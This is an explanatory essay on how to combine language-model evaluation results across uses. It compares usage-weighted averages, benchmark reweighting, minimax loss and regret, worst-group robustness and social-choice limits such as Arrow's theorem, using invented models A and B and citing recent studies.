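For the other activities they used synthetic requests. A language model played a worker answering an interviewer's questions about how a chatbot could save time, and the researchers' software turned the answers into requests. Another model then checked that each request was plausible for a worker and contained enough information to answer. The synthetic requests are a usable but imperfect substitute for real ones. On 20 activities with both kinds, the real and synthetic rankings had an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

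Wan and colleagues tested ten models on 226 of these benchmarks. A language model judged whether each response was better or worse than one from a reference model, o3-mini. Rankings were similar across activities. Among the 143 benchmarks built from real requests, 37 had a clear winner, and gpt-oss-120b won 35 of those.

If this pattern holds generally, the choice of weights matters much less than the example of A and B suggests, because a model that is best at nearly everything ranks first under nearly any weights. The pattern also fits what Moondra and colleagues found, which is that sorting Arena votes by task changed the rankings little.

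This result has several limitations. The ten models were older ones, such as o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and did not include some of the expensive frontier models. With only 50 requests per benchmark, 106 of the 143 activities had no clear winner, so the test may have been too small to detect some differences. Using a language model as judge could also make the rankings look more uniform than they are, since a judge that prefers a certain style will prefer it in every activity.

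More importantly, the judge compared the quality of responses, not the consequences of errors. A judge that counted wrong answers would rank A above B for triage, the one use in which B is better. EconEvals therefore shows that one kind of quality carries over well from one activity to another, but whether losses do too is an open question.

Models' scores were furthest apart on activities that involve instructing or advising people, and closest together on keeping records. The weight on instructing and advising would therefore have the most influence on how far apart the models' weighted averages are.

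### Weights that nobody chose

Averaging a model's results across existing benchmarks also applies weights, even if nobody chose them. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched the tasks in 43 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) to the occupations in O\*NET. According to Wan and colleagues, this study found that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes into topics like maths and coding, although the related occupations make up only 3.5% of US jobs.

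The study's text puts computer and mathematical occupations at 7.6% of employment, but the lower figure is more plausible. According to The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, a chart in the study shows 5.2 million workers in those occupations. If that were 7.6% of the total, the United States would have about 68 million jobs, less than half the real number. Anthropic's June report puts their share at 4%.

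The benchmarks contain few examples from other fields. About 88% of management work is digital, but management accounts for 1.4% of the examples. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%. The researchers attribute the imbalance to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to describe and a computer can check the results. An average over these benchmarks therefore gives most weight to the work that is easiest to test.

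### What people use chatbots for

Records of actual use are a more defensible source of weights, but they differ widely between products. Computer and mathematical work makes up roughly 30% of Claude usage, according to Anthropic's June report, while programming is a relatively small share of ChatGPT conversations. Part of the difference comes from what the companies count. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably underrepresents business and technical uses.

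The shares also change quickly. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that messages to ChatGPT were split about equally between work and other purposes in June 2024, but roughly 73% were unrelated to work by July 2025. Work messages more than tripled over that period, but their share fell because other messages grew about eightfold. In early 2026, health-related documentation was among the fastest-growing workplace tasks on consumer accounts, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), which gives no figure for it.

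Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude's consumer site, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) attributes some of this to students' winter holidays and an influx of casual users. Use also became more varied, with the ten most common tasks falling from 24% to 19% of traffic, according to The Decoder. A test limited to the top ten would therefore miss about four-fifths of the later traffic.

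The mix of uses changes even with the day of the week. The June report shows personal use rising from about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends, when people ask more medical questions. If triage made up 4% of requests on weekdays and 8% at weekends, A would be the better model on weekdays and B at weekends. Tax questions were also eight times as common just before the US filing deadline as on an average day in May. Evaluators who take their weights from a single week in April may therefore get a ranking that doesn't hold in other weeks.

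Weighting by computing power instead of by requests would shift the average towards highly paid work. Claude conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as many tokens as those about tasks from the worst-paid third. But pay and token use are only loosely related. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only about a twentieth as many tokens. Weighting by tokens would therefore give very little weight to pharmacy, where mistakes can be dangerous.

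How often people use a model for a task also differs from how important the task is to them. Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions. The scientists Anthropic surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results than analyzing it.

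### Reweighting existing benchmarks

Evaluators can adapt a test to each mix of uses by keeping the questions that models have already answered and changing how much each one counts. This takes less work than writing new questions for every mix.

Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, learn the weights from pairs of models. If $x_i$ lists model $i$'s results on every question and $w$ lists the weights, the model's score is $s_i = w^\mathsf{T}x_i$. For each pair in which users prefer model $i$ to model $j$, the method adds a penalty of

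$$\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big),$$

which is small if $i$ scores well above $j$ and large if it scores well below. A computer then searches for the weights with the lowest total penalty. Questions that good models in this sense tend to get right end up counting for more.

They tried this on results from more than 4,000 models and about 21,000 questions, and tested the weights on large models that had not been used to choose them. The ordinary average put 54% of pairs in the right order for helpfulness, barely better than chance, and the reweighted average put 78% in the right order. With a second measure of helpfulness, the figure rose only from 48% to 62%, and using only the task that best matched the preferences did just as well.

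The method normally needs about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, although 20 models were enough when the researchers chose the most useful ones with hindsight. A bigger limitation is that the preferences were simulated by reward models, which are programs trained to predict which answer a person or another AI model would choose. The weights therefore reflect these programs' predictions, which may have little to do with how serious a mistake is.

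In principle, evaluators could replace the preferences with a ranking of models by their actual losses in some mix of uses. This could save work, although it sounds circular because the evaluation is supposed to produce such a ranking. Evaluators could measure losses carefully for a few models in expensive trials, and then use the reweighted questions to estimate where new models would rank.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines how a benchmark weights easy and hard questions. If most of its questions are easy, its average score mainly reflects performance on easy questions, even if the intended uses are hard. The paper places difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1 and measures the mismatch, $d$, as the average distance the questions would have to move along that scale to match a target distribution, which can represent a desired mix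 of applications.

If the gap between two models' success rates changes by at most $L$ per unit of difficulty, a mismatch of $d$ between the benchmark's distribution of difficulty and the target's can change the difference in the models' scores by at most $L \times d$. With $L=1$ and $d=0.1$, that is ten percentage points. A model that leads by more than ten points under the target must also lead on the benchmark, but a smaller lead could be reversed. Ten of the 25 benchmarks examined had a mismatch of at least 0.1 compared with an even spread of difficulty.

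Sun and colleagues recommend the even spread as a default for evaluators who have no information about the intended uses. Suppose an evaluator knows how far one model is ahead of another on average across the difficulty scale, but not where its advantage lies. An uneven target might give little weight to the difficulties where most of that advantage lies, which would shrink the measured lead. They prove that only the even spread guarantees that the measured lead equals the average lead.

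Whether weight is spread evenly over difficulty depends on the scale used to measure difficulty. Here, difficulty is estimated from which models fail which questions, then rescaled to fit between 0 and 1. Squaring these numbers would keep the questions in the same order, but an even spread on the new scale would give half of the total weight to questions above 0.71 on the old scale instead of above 0.5. Similarly, the effect of weighting uses equally depends on how finely the evaluator divides them, so an evaluator with no information about uses can't avoid favouring some of them.

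### Private records and shifting habits

The most practical objection to averaging is that outsiders can't see the usage data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most of it. Researchers elsewhere can rely on the analyses those companies choose to publish, or they can study public datasets, which lean towards casual use.

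To weight by use, evaluators need only the share of each use, not the conversations themselves. OpenAI lets anyone download monthly shares of ChatGPT messages by work activity. In an Anthropic pilot, three outside research groups designed studies and the company collected the data for them. Rough shares may be enough. To choose between A and B, for example, an evaluator needs to know only whether triage is above or below 6% of requests. However, outsiders have to trust the companies' categories, and few of the published categories separate an urgent symptom from a question about vitamins.

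A deeper problem is that people use a model for what it does well. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) links growth in multimedia messages to the company's release of a new image model in April 2026. Usage records from before the release would have given images too little weight.

Weighting losses by each provider's own usage records can make every model look like the best one. Suppose people notice that model B gives safer medical advice, so triage makes up 10% of B's requests but only 2% of A's. Each provider could then accurately report that its own model has the lower average loss for its own customers. A's provider would report 1.86 for A and 2.72 for B, while B's provider would report 4.16 for A and 3.31 for B.

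Using the same weights for both models removes the contradiction, much as statisticians compare prices over time by pricing a fixed basket of goods, but someone still has to choose the weights. Pooling both companies' records would favour the more popular product and ignore uses that people have not yet taken up. Wan and colleagues estimate that language models could save at least a quarter of the time needed for 7,159 work tasks in the O\*NET list, but 79% of those tasks have little or no recorded Claude use. EconEvals makes it possible to weight by all work, which would include these tasks. However, the evaluator would then rely on a forecast of what people will do, and the estimates of time saved come from simulated workers.

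### Rare errors and absent victims

Critics of averaging often worry that rare uses where failures are severe will barely affect the total. This is a serious problem for scores based on pass rates. If every use is scored between 0% and 100%, failing every time on a use with a 2% share lowers the total by at most two points.

This is less of a problem when the loss reflects consequences. In the first mix, triage makes up 2% of requests but contributes €0.60 of A's €1.86, or about a third. A use that accounts for one request in a million would add €0.10 to the average loss per request if its own expected loss were €100,000.

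Measuring such losses is harder. Suppose an evaluator tests A on 50 triage requests, the number EconEvals uses for each activity. A misses 14 emergencies in 10,000 requests, so there is a 93% chance that it will miss none in the test. The evaluator would probably see about one needless hospital visit from A and three from B, and would conclude that A was better at triage.

The solution is to test the dangerous cases separately and apply the weights afterwards. If the evaluator tried each model on 1,000 emergencies, A would miss about 140 and B about 20. Emergencies make up 1% of triage requests, so multiplying each miss rate by 0.01 gives its correct contribution to the average. This method can't help with a use that nobody has listed, or with one so rare that its frequency is a guess.

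Some people would object to the average even if every number in it were correct, because it counts a €20,000 loss to one person the same as a €1 loss to each of 20,000 people. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a rule that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, such as judging a model by its worst use.

Usage records also cover only the people who use the model, and leave out others harmed by its errors. If A overlooks a security flaw in a piece of code, the developer who asked for the review may lose an afternoon, but the software's customers may lose their savings. In a triage service, needless hospital visits lengthen the wait for other patients.

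Evaluators can address this by counting harm to everyone affected in the loss, without changing the weights. Suppose the code-review losses of 2 and 4 count only harm to the developer, and including harm to customers raises them to 20 and 40. With triage at 10%, A's score becomes 8.79 and B's 12.57, so A ranks first again. This method requires an estimate of harm to people who don't appear in the data, which is much harder to obtain than a count of requests.

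Including third parties can also change what counts as an error. A scammer who asks for a convincing phishing email is satisfied if the model writes one, so the response would count as a success under user ratings. But the loss to the victim increases with the quality of the email.

### Adding euros to emergencies

A weighted sum makes sense only if all the losses are in the same unit. The example uses euros, but a badly worded email mainly wastes time, while a missed emergency can result in a death. Many people would refuse to measure both on one scale.

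The problem also arises when the stakes are lower. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) combines results from four benchmarks into a weighted score. The best set-up scored 0.776, while another scored 0.758 and needed less memory. Whether the higher score is worth the extra memory depends on the user's hardware and budget, so the average can't determine which set-up is better for a particular user.

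One reply is that people make such trade-offs anyway. A health service implicitly compares lives with money when it decides how many ambulances to pay for, whether or not it states the exchange rate. But a health service has a budget and some authority to make that decision. It's less clear that a company publishing a leaderboard has any authority to decide how much other people's lives count compared with their time.

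The evaluator can avoid some of the dispute by reporting the exchange rate at which the ranking would change. With triage at 2% of requests, B overtakes A only if all harm in triage counts at least 3.15 times as much as the example assumes. People who think a missed emergency costs €20,000 and people who think it costs €40,000 can then agree on A. People who reject any exchange rate can still rank the models for each use, but they have to combine the rankings without knowing how large the differences are.

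## Judging a model by its worst use

A worst-case rule scores a model by the use in which it does worst. A million well-written emails then can't make up for dangerous medical advice, and nobody has to decide how much weight each use deserves. "Worst" can mean the highest loss or the highest regret. Minimax loss picks the model with the lowest maximum loss, and minimax regret picks the model with the lowest maximum regret:

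$$\min_M \max_u L_u(M) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_M \max_u \Big[L_u(M)-\min_{M'}L_u(M')\Big],$$

where $M'$ can be any model in the comparison.

In the original table, the highest loss is 30 for A and 10 for B, and the highest regret is 20 for A and 2 for B. Both rules therefore pick B, whatever the mix of requests.

The rules come from the theory of decisions under uncertainty, where someone must act without knowing the true state of the world. According to the University of St Andrews, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed minimising the maximum expected loss in his first paper on the subject and developed the idea in a 1950 book. *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) quotes Wald's view that this rule is generally reasonable when the probabilities of the possible states are unknown. Leonard Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" in the 1951 paper that introduced minimax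 regret.

In Wald's problem only one state is true, but people put a general-purpose model to all of its uses at once. An evaluator therefore needs some other reason to judge the model only by its worst use. Perhaps nobody knows how requests divide among the uses, or the evaluator objects to offsetting one person's large loss with many small gains.

### A use that is hard for every model

Suppose people also use the models to forecast rare disasters, which both do badly. A costs 40 per request and B costs 41.

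| Use | A's loss | B's loss | A's regret | B's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email drafting | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Code review | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Symptom triage | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Disaster forecasting | 40 | 41 | 0 | 1 |
| Highest | 40 | 41 | 20 | 2 |

Minimax loss now selects A. Because forecasting is hard, it alone determines the choice, even though the models hardly differ on it. B's large advantage in triage no longer counts. Minimax regret still selects B because it excludes losses that no available model could have avoided.

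Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe the same problem in planning energy infrastructure, where one disaster scenario can determine the whole plan even if the choice of plan makes almost no difference to the disaster. They also compared minimax loss with minimax regret on problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 with minimax loss and 0.329 with minimax regret. Choosing the option with the lowest average cost across the two scenarios would give 0.325, the best possible result, so minimax regret came close to it without using the probabilities.

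Noise can distort minimax loss in the same way. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which a forecaster must use one number to predict two quantities. One quantity is always 0.1, and the other is a coin flip that gives 0 or 1. The forecaster can choose 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error. Under minimax loss, the forecaster chooses 0.6, because its loss on the coin is slightly lower (0.26 against 0.29). But most of that loss is unavoidable, since even the ideal forecast for the coin, 0.5, would lose 0.25. Under minimax regret, which here compares each forecast with the better of the two on each quantity, the forecaster chooses 0.3, because its highest regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6.

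### How a third model can change the winner

Minimax regret has a different weakness. Suppose a company releases a specialised model C, which costs 0 in disaster forecasting and 50 in every other use. (It has nothing to do with the model C that A dominated in the earlier example.) The regrets are now:

| Use | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email drafting | 0 | 1 | 49 |
| Code review | 0 | 2 | 48 |
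| Symptom triage | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Disaster forecasting | 40 | 41 | 0 |
| Highest | 40 | 41 | 49 |

Adding C switches the minimax-regret choice from B to A, although neither A nor B has changed and C ranks last. C is evidence that much better forecasts are possible, but that counts almost equally against A and B, so it is a poor reason to prefer one over the other.

Decision theorists call this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes it as well known. A new model can affect the choice between existing models only if it beats them all in some use, because otherwise the best existing result in each use remains the comparator.

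Minimax regret can still be manipulated. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly best in at least one scenario, someone could make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a rival option. (The rival described in their proof doesn't always work, but a more extreme one does.) They worry about firms bidding for public projects, since Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret to help choose which parts of the electricity network to reinforce. A developer who wanted A at the top of a leaderboard could likewise enter C.

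Minimax regret can also produce cycles in pairwise comparisons, where one option beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Measuring regret against the median option rather than the best is less sensitive to extreme losses, but it doesn't help when there are only three models. In the example, it also picks B before C is added and A afterwards.

In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff considered minimax regret's dependence on irrelevant alternatives a very serious objection to it. Manski replies that this dependence matters only if it leads to worse decisions, and that minimax regret never picks a dominated option when it picks only one. This defence is reasonable for someone choosing a single model for themselves, but weaker for a public ranking, where the order of models A and B would depend on which other models were entered.

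Minimax regret sometimes makes a choice that looks wrong. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models and two settings. The first model has losses of 0 and 1, the second has losses of 0.5 and 0.9, and the third has a loss of slightly more than 0.5 in the first setting and 0.4 in the second. The third seems clearly preferable to the second, but minimax regret picks the second. It would have picked the third if the first model had not been in the comparison.

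### Between the average and the worst case

Evaluators can protect people in the worst uses without letting a single use determine the result. One way is to average a model's losses over its worst few uses. Over each model's worst two of the four uses, A averages 35 and B averages 25.5, so B ranks higher despite its slightly worse forecasts. The evaluator still has to decide how many uses to include.

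A minimum standard sets a limit on the loss in each use. The evaluator rejects any model that exceeds a limit and ranks the rest by their average loss. With limits of 15 for triage and 45 for forecasting, A fails and B passes. The limits can differ between uses so that one hard task doesn't rule out every model. However, a small measurement error near a limit can change whether a model passes.

Agarwal and Zhang describe a version from earlier research that limits regret instead of loss. With a regret limit of 5, model B passes until model C is added, and then all three fail. Whether a model passes a limit on loss doesn't depend on which other models are available.

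A third method uses whatever the evaluator knows about how common each use is. Instead of settling on one use distribution, the evaluator chooses a set $W$ of plausible ones and scores each model by its highest average loss:

$$\max_{w\in W}\sum_u w_u L_u(M).$$

This example returns to the original three uses and keeps emails and code review in the same proportion as before. Both models do worst when triage is most common, so only the upper limit on triage's share matters.

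| Triage's share of requests | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2% | 1.86 | 2.72 | A |
| 1% to 5% | 2.72 | 2.94 | A |
| 1% to 10% | 4.16 | 3.31 | B |
| 0% to 100% | 30 | 10 | B |

Plain averaging and minimax loss are the extremes of this method. If $W$ contains only one distribution, the score is the plain average. If it contains every possible distribution, the score is the loss in the worst use, because an average can't be higher than its highest component. Averaging the worst two of four uses is the case where no use may have a weight above one half.

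Anderson and Zachary point out that evaluators can use partial knowledge too, such as which of two scenarios is more likely. Suppose we know only that emails are at least as common as triage requests. The worst mix for either model is then half emails and half triage requests, where A scores 15.5 and B scores 6.

The method also works with regret, but it can favour a different model. When triage's share is between 1% and 10%, A's highest regret is 0.84, at a 10% share, and B's is 1.07, at a 1% share. Regret therefore favours A, even though loss favours B. An evaluator who uses a range still has to choose between regret and loss.

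### Evidence from worst-group tests

Machine-learning researchers have mostly studied worst-case performance across groups of cases within one task. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on data with misleading patterns. In one dataset, waterbirds usually appeared in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land, so a classifier could do well on average by relying on the background. The researchers compared ordinary training with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which tries to reduce the loss of whichever group has the highest loss.

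| Task | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO, stopped early: average | Group DRO, stopped early: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy fell by one to four percentage points, while worst-group accuracy rose by 12 to 47. Group DRO helped little on two of the three tasks until the researchers stopped training early. Large networks can memorise all their training data, so no group had a high training loss for the method to reduce. Ordinary classifiers were at least 99.9% accurate on every group in training, and only separate test cases revealed their weaknesses.

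Later work suggests that much of the gain comes from giving rare groups more weight rather than from the worst-case rule. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) reports that training on equal numbers of examples from each group gave 85.6% worst-group accuracy on the hair-colour task, close to the 86.9% from group DRO. *Change is Hard* (2023) found, across more than 10,000 trained models, that specialised methods improved worst-group accuracy only when training and test data differed in certain ways.

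A good worst-group score is also weak evidence of how a model will perform if the group itself changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a test in which most methods became noticeably less accurate on the smallest group after its mix of bird species changed. A triage model that does well on the emergencies in a test might similarly fail during an outbreak of a new disease.

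Protecting the worst group can also raise average accuracy. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) includes an experiment with income data in which conditions changed after training. Ordinary training gave 55% accuracy on average and 8% for the worst group. Group DRO, which protects the worst group, raised these to 70% and 56%.

Language-model researchers have tried similar methods on data sources that are closer to separate uses. In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a model more on the source where it currently seems weakest. Their method had the highest minimum accuracy in five of six main comparisons. On commonsense questions, the minimum rose from 77.9% to 84.9% compared with sampling the sources equally, and the average also rose. But on maths problems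 and instruction following, the minimum rose only from 27.2% to 28.5%, while the average fell from 39.4% to 37.9%.

The weakest source also kept changing, about 41 times per 1,000 steps in one type of training. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model's worst use will stay its worst after an update. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, so the size of the gains may not carry over to the largest models.

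Researchers can also define the groups by difficulty. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, gave more weight or more attempts to groups of maths problems that a model often got wrong. The share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose by about a tenth. This is evidence that focusing on a model's weak spots can improve its overall performance, but it doesn't show which model a hospital should buy.

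### What an average score can hide

Average scores hide more on some benchmarks than on others. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, examined 19 benchmarks with 36 models. They grouped questions that produced similar responses from a model, measured how evenly its accuracy was spread across the groups, and removed questions from overrepresented groups. After the removal, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed fairly stable, while scores on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, often changed significantly.

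The choice of rule can also change how much progress models seem to have made. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reanalysed the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten broad abilities. GPT-5's ordinary average was 58% and GPT-4's was 27%. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5 scored 16% and GPT-4 roughly zero. GPT-5's main weakness was storing long-term memories, where it scored zero.

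A single zero would make a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The score depends heavily on the number chosen. Making it 10,000 times larger, which would still leave it at 1% or less, would raise GPT-5's score from 16% to about 40%. Fourati considers the minimum too crude for most purposes because it changes only when the weakest ability improves, and recommends averaging over a range of means from lenient to strict. The strict means in that range are still very sensitive to the replacement for zero.

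### Assessments of dangerous capabilities

AI developers already use a form of worst-case evaluation when they assess dangerous capabilities. Before releasing a powerful model, they may test whether it could give somebody substantial help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Testers try to get the best performance they can from the model, since a determined user would do the same. The rarity of such requests hardly affects the result, and the model's skill at ordinary tasks, such as writing emails, doesn't affect it at all.

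When a model is judged by its worst use, such as writing a scammer's phishing email, completing the task well is the bad outcome, so a more capable model gets a worse result unless its safeguards work. Testers may also compare what a person can do with the model to what the same person could do with a search engine or a textbook, so that they don't attribute to the model harm that would have happened anyway.

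These assessments work more like a minimum standard than a ranking. If a model crosses a threshold for even one of the listed dangers, the developer is supposed to add safeguards or delay the release. The EU AI Act has a related category for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

### The list of uses

A common objection is that whoever writes the list of uses decides the result. Adding disaster forecasting to the list changed the minimax choice from B to A. Anderson and Zachary show that a few scenarios can determine a decision, no matter how many the planners consider. When planners choose two continuous quantities, such as the capacities of two power lines, at most three scenarios determine the minimax plan under standard mathematical assumptions.

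A model's worst score, like its average across uses, depends on how finely the evaluator divides the uses. Suppose nine-tenths of triage requests concern adults, for whom A's loss is 10, and the rest concern infants, for whom it is 210. A's average loss on triage is still 30, but treating infants as a separate use raises its worst score from 30 to 210. If the evaluator kept dividing, every request would eventually be its own use, and the score would be the loss on the model's single worst answer.

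Smaller groups are also more likely to score badly by chance. If a model is 90% accurate in each of 50 uses and the evaluator asks 20 questions about each, there is an 89% chance that at least one use will score 75% or less. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of test datasets, addresses this problem in its dataset of online comments by using a test set three times the original size and leaving out one group for lack of data. Evaluators who use a worst-group score must still choose a loss within each group. For these comments, *WILDS* counts false positives and false negatives equally.

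Averages also depend on which uses are listed. Evaluators can reduce manipulation by publishing the uses, the reasons for including them and the comparison models before they test any models. This prevents anyone from adding a use or a comparison model after seeing which model would win, though it doesn't make the list neutral.

### Terrible uses and lost benefits

Another objection is that every capable model has some terrible use. A model that can explain chemistry can help a poisoner, so minimax loss might favour a model that can't do anything. Using regret seems to solve this because it leaves out harm that all models would cause equally, but it would also leave out the harm done when every developer releases models that help with the same attacks. For misuse, it is better to compare each model with what would happen if the user had no model. Suppose an attack would cause €1,000 of expected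 harm with model A's help, €1,001 with model B's and €100 with neither. A's regret is then €0 and B's is €1, although each model adds about €900 of expected harm.

Choosing a model by its worst case can also mean giving up large benefits. Suppose model R refuses every request, so people have to find help elsewhere, with a loss of 5 for emails, 10 for code review, 12 for triage and 15 for forecasting. R has the lowest maximum loss, because 15 is less than 40 or 41. Yet anyone who mostly wants help with emails would be much better off with A or B.

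A version of B that refused only forecasting requests would be better than R. Its losses would be 2, 4, 10 and 15, so its worst loss would match R's and it would do better in the other three uses. Blocking the dangerous uses can therefore preserve most of the benefits, provided that the developer can recognise dangerous requests and users can't easily disguise them.

Minimax can pick a model that doesn't have the lowest average loss under any distribution of uses. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options and three scenarios. The first option has losses of 4, 3 and 3, the second 0, 5 and 2, and the third 5, 0 and 0. Minimax picks the first because its worst loss is 4, while the other two each have a worst loss of 5. But whatever the probabilities of the scenarios, one of the other two has a lower average loss.

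### Irreversible harm and unknown probabilities

Defenders of worst-case rules can accept losing some benefits if the harm is irreversible. A company can correct a bad email or compensate a customer for faulty code, but no number of good emails makes up for a death or a pandemic. Irreversibility alone doesn't rule out averaging, since an evaluator could assign irreversible harm a very large loss. The argument for worst-case rules is stronger when nobody can estimate the probability of the harm.

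Suppose a successful attack would cost €1 billion, and the chance of a request leading to one is between one in 100 billion and one in 10 million. This risk then adds between €0.01 and €100 to the average loss per request. When triage makes up 2% of requests, A's average loss from the three ordinary uses is €1.86, so the added amount could be negligible or far exceed it. A precise average would only reflect a guess about the probability of an attack.

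But pure minimax loss ignores probabilities even when there is good evidence about them. Savage complained that the rule could lead people to act as if they were completely ignorant, however much relevant evidence they had. Manski confirms that doctors who use the rule to choose between treatments can end up ignoring the results of a clinical trial altogether. For the same reason, learning that only one request in a million concerned triage would not change the minimax ranking of A and B.

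A range of probabilities avoids this problem because evaluators can narrow it as they learn more. They can observe how often people ask for help with emails, so the range can be narrow and the result will be close to an ordinary average. The range has to stay wide for a kind of attack that has never happened, so the most harmful plausible use will affect the result much more.

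## Combining rankings when uses share no unit of loss

Averages and worst-case rules both require comparing the size of losses across uses. An evaluator can't identify a model's worst use without deciding, for example, whether bad medical advice does more harm than a bad email. An evaluator who can't say how many poor poems are as bad as one missed diagnosis may still know which model writes better poems and which one misses fewer illnesses. The evaluator then has to combine these rankings.

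Scoring every use from 0 to 100 doesn't create a common unit. Suppose model A scores 60 for poetry and 90 for diagnosis, and model B scores 50 and 96. A has the higher average, 75 against 73. If a different marking scheme gave A 55 for poetry and left B at 50, B would have the higher average, 73 against 72.5, even though the same judge would still prefer A's poetry.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) replaced some of the correct answers in a test with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that test but should not change their order. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six tests, the most disruptive combination of these changes moved one of 100 models by about 85 places. Their search could randomise nearly all of a test's answers, which is almost the same as deleting the test, but when they kept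 at least half of the answers in every test, the largest move was still about 45 places.

### A cycle with three models

Zhang and Hardt suggest thinking of a benchmark as an election in which the models are the candidates and the tasks are the voters. The same idea works for uses. Here are three invented models and their rankings in three uses:

| Use | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
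| Poetry | X | Y | Z |
| Diagnosis | Y | Z | X |
| Contract review | Z | X | Y |

The obvious rule, pairwise majority, ranks one model above another if it does better in more of the uses, but the results can be circular. Suppose model X beats model Y in poetry and contract review, Y beats model Z in poetry and diagnosis, and Z beats X in diagnosis and contract review. Whichever model the evaluator puts first, another beats it in two of the three uses. The French philosopher Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

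### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. With at least three models and at least two uses, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- **Coherent ranking:** the result puts all the models in order, possibly with ties, and contains no cycles.
- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
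- **Pareto:** if one model ranks above another in every use, it ranks above it overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two models depends only on how they compare with each other in each use, and not on where any third model ranks.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single use settles the overall order regardless of the rest.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for comparing two models that treats all uses alike, treats all models alike, and responds to extra support in the right direction. This is part of the reason, since majority rule produces the cycle above. Arrow's result is stronger because it also covers rules that treat uses unequally. In the example, unequal votes help only if one use has more than half of them, which makes that use a dictator.

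Many benchmarks avoid cycles by giving up independence. The mean win rate, for instance, is the share of comparisons a model wins against all the others, averaged over tasks. If there are no ties, it gives the same order as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting method that awards points for each place in a ranking. Zhang and Hardt show the cost with an example of nine tasks, where a fourth model, W, joins the other three:

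| Number of tasks | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

Before W is added, X and Y tie with 10 wins each and Z has 7. Afterwards Y has 19 and X has 16, because Y beats W on all nine tasks and X beats it on only six. (The paper gives X 17 wins, which doesn't affect the order.) Adding W breaks the tie even though neither X nor Y has changed. Minimax regret similarly depends on which models are in the comparison.

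On more than half of the eleven real benchmarks tested, adding well-chosen weaker models could shift a leading model's rank by at least half the number of leading models, though several of these benchmarks had only about five leading models. Overall rankings tended to be less stable on benchmarks whose tasks ranked the models more differently. This is a problem for evaluating general-purpose models, because an evaluator has most reason to include uses that favour different models.

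### How often real rankings conflict

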